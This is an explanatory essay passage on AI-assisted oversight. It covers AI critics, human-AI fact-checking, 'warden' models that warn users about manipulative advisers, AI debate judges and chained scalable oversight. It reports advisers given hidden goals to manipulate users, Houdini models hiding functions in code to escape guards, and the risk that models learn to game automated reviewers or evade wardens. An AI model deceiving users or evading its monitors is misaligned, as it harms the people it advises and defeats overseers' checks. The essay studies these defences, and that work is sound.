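Some AI critics miss most errors. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model checked its own solutions to mathematics problems. An early version recognised 98.8% of its correct answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. If we treat these verdicts like those of the quiz takers who talked to Claude, the model's d′ is about 1.05, almost the same as the quiz takers' d′ when they worked alone. This means it had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, even though it approved nearly everything. Rewarding accurate criticism raised the share of faulty reasoning steps it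 caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, although another AI model decided which steps were faulty.

A critic may also be weaker than the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes filtering the critic's comments before the stronger model learns from them. The stronger model revises its answer after reading a comment, and the filter keeps the comment only if the new answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful. This guards against misleading criticism, but it works only where developers already know the correct answers.

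### Evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried dividing fact-checking between people and an AI system according to who was better at each part. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each of which careful human raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

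The researchers accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people recruited through Prolific. The AI was right on 60.5% of those 280 sentences, and the human majority was right on 71.3%. The table shows accuracy on the full set.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
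| AI, with people deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The last step looks small because people decided only about 15% of the cases. If the researchers kept the same 280 sentences, people's accuracy on them must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of help. Showing people only search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and didn't harm them when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. This was especially harmful because the AI was worse than the people it advised.

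As the raters became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether its AI helper still improves accuracy. Even so, people who were less accurate than the AI overall improved the final result, which had stopped happening in chess. They were not professional fact-checkers, who might have contributed more.

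### A warden in the conversation

A helper can also protect someone while another AI system is trying to persuade them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a model that reads the conversation and sends the user private warnings. The warden can't block or change the other system's messages, and the user can ignore the warnings.

Each of the 120 participants chose a job candidate, picked an investment fund, decided which business plan to present to a board, and set a coding assistant's access to their files. In two of these four scenarios, chosen at random, their AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling them a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two, it honestly tried to help. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

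The hidden persuader got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios, but by only 19 points in the hiring scenario, a drop that could be due to chance.

When the adviser was honest, the warden lowered the share of participants who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment scenario, it sometimes treated an honest adviser's focus on the best expected return as a sign of manipulation. When a coding assistant had a good reason to ask for access to a folder, users with a warden often offered to send individual files instead. That counted as a failure for the assistant, but it may have been a sensible compromise.

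If the warning had only made people more suspicious, it should have reduced honest and dishonest advisers' success about equally. Dishonest advisers' success fell much more, which suggests that people became better at telling the two apart. The researchers' simulations, in which AI models played the users, also suggest this. After statistical adjustment, honest advisers' success fell from 93.0% to 82.3% and dishonest advisers' from 32.2% to 7.4%. If we treat following an honest adviser as accepting a true claim, d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.4.

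Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a share m of conversations involves a hidden persuader. For every 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35.0m successful manipulations and causes 8.6(1 − m) wrong decisions with honest advisers. If both errors are equally bad, the warden does more harm than good when m is below about 20%. If a successful manipulation is ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal, that threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for someone answering a stranger's investment offer than for someone asking a chatbot about recipes.

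The simulations also suggest that a warden can help without being as capable as the persuader. Hidden persuaders succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as strong as the persuader. The warden's explanations seem to matter too, since in a smaller comparison persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could send only a fixed warning. But simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so these numbers are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a person.

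In the experiment with people, the persuader was told to pursue its hidden goal but wasn't trained against the warden. A persuader that practised against the same warden thousands of times would probably learn to avoid whatever triggers a warning, much as trained critics learned which tricks worked on an AI judge. The participants also had the information they needed to decide well, such as each fund's chances of paying out. A warden can tell them to trust their own calculations, but that advice doesn't help someone who can't do the calculation.

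### Can persuasive models judge arguments?

A model that argues well does not necessarily judge arguments the way people do, which matters if developers leave the judging entirely to AI helpers. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and an AI model and 13 between two models. The models were fairly persuasive. Among people who listened to audio versions, those who did not know AI was involved reported changing their minds in 62% of cases, compared with about 34% for those who knew or suspected it.

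Five professional annotators then scored the transcripts, without knowing at first that some debaters were AI. They assessed whether each argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and how strong the argument was, and they named a winner. Four other AI models did the same. The annotators agreed closely about the arguments, with a kappa of 0.86, but the best model's average agreement with them was about 0.3.

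The models were also less consistent, naming the debater with the higher total score as the winner 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the annotators. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, but no model called more than 4%. The models chose the second debater, which was the AI in debates between a person and an AI, 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. The models could favor AI writing or just the second debater, since the order of arguments also affected the decisions of some AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

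The data can't establish De Wynter and Yuan's conclusion that the models don't understand the debates. The annotators' agreement on who won was only 0.41 (kappa), so there was no firm standard for judging the models' choice of winner. An annotator can also reasonably decide that one excellent argument outweighs several decent ones. The sample was small, and the judging models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are well behind today's best. The result is still a good reason to test how well a model judges separately from how well it argues.

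### A chain of overseers

AI systems may eventually become too capable for people to supervise, even with an AI helper. One proposal is a chain in which people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

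The researchers treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch or resist the other player, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape oversight. Many models played both roles against one another, and the researchers used the Elo formula to rate each model separately in each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general capability. They expect skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

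In the debate game, the judge played the Guard and the debaters were Houdinis. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests that improving the judge would help even against very strong debaters. In another game, the Houdini hid a function in a program. Stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their hidden functions worked. Guards found the working functions of stronger Houdinis as easily as those of weaker ones.

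From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points more capable than the first overseer, using the number of steps that gave the best chance. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates for the other three games were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but these aren't directly comparable with the debate estimate because a player who acts at random almost never wins those games.

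These figures are also extrapolations. The models in the experiments ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so no two were 400 points apart. Those ratings measure public approval, which is an awkward proxy for capability in a study of oversight. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect.

An invented example shows why several small steps can work better than one large one. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game, so it beats an equally capable system ten times out of eleven, and each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. The system to be controlled is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. If every step must succeed, the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

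| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 84.9% | 27.0% |

Four steps are better than one because each overseer faces a more manageable opponent, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues show that a single step would be best if the overseer had no built-in advantage, so adding steps can't fix a method that favours the system being supervised.

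Multiplying the percentages assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. The four-step chain could succeed up to 76% of the time if the same circumstances caused every failure, but only about 4% of the time if the failures never coincided. Engels and colleagues measured single steps, so their experiments can't show where in that range a real chain would fall. An overseer that passed its own check with a hidden flaw might be unable to see the same flaw in its successor. People would then become more confident with each successful check, even though the later checks added no protection.

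### Who checks the helper?

A helper is least useful when it misses the same errors as the system it checks. At OpenAI, according to Trębacz, the same Codex model both writes code and reviews it. *ACT as Human* (2025), a paper on labelling data with AI, cites research in which models favoured their own outputs, and reports better results when a different model did the criticising. Using models from different developers should therefore help, though mixed juries of AI models still shared many mistakes. People can offer a more independent opinion. In Google DeepMind's experiment, they helped because their accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

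Helpers can also be persuasive when they are wrong. Participants gave the warden an average of 3.9 out of 5 for trust, although some of its warnings were mistaken. A company that controlled a popular warden could use it to steer people away from advice from the company's rivals. Helpers can mislead the judge less easily if they have to give quotations that the judge can check. CriticGPT, for example, attached every comment to a passage of the answer. But a helper can choose accurate quotations that give a false impression, just as GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims. Some flaws can't be shown by quoting a single passage. McAleese and colleagues point out that a real bug can be spread across many lines of a program, a case they did not test.

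The people in charge may also stop checking. Trębacz warns that developers can rely too heavily on the automated reviewer, and that models may learn to game its checks. A programmer who has seen the reviewer catch a hundred bugs has less reason to read the code, and eventually the human approval adds nothing. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI less blindly if they had to decide for themselves before seeing its advice. Deciding first takes more time, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to drop this requirement.

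Random audits by experts are a cheaper protection. Suppose 2% of the cases that a helper and its human partner approve are wrongly approved. If experts thoroughly review 150 approved cases, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98^150). If only one approval in 1,000 is wrong, they need about 3,000 reviews for the same chance. The cases must be chosen at random, and the AI systems must not be able to tell which ones the experts will review.

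Audits work only for flaws that an expert can recognise with enough time, and they are much better at measuring common errors than at stopping rare ones. If a company audits 1% of its decisions, it has a 1% chance of catching any particular disastrous one. Experts would have to review every decision where one mistake could be disastrous, such as whether to give an AI system control over its own monitoring.
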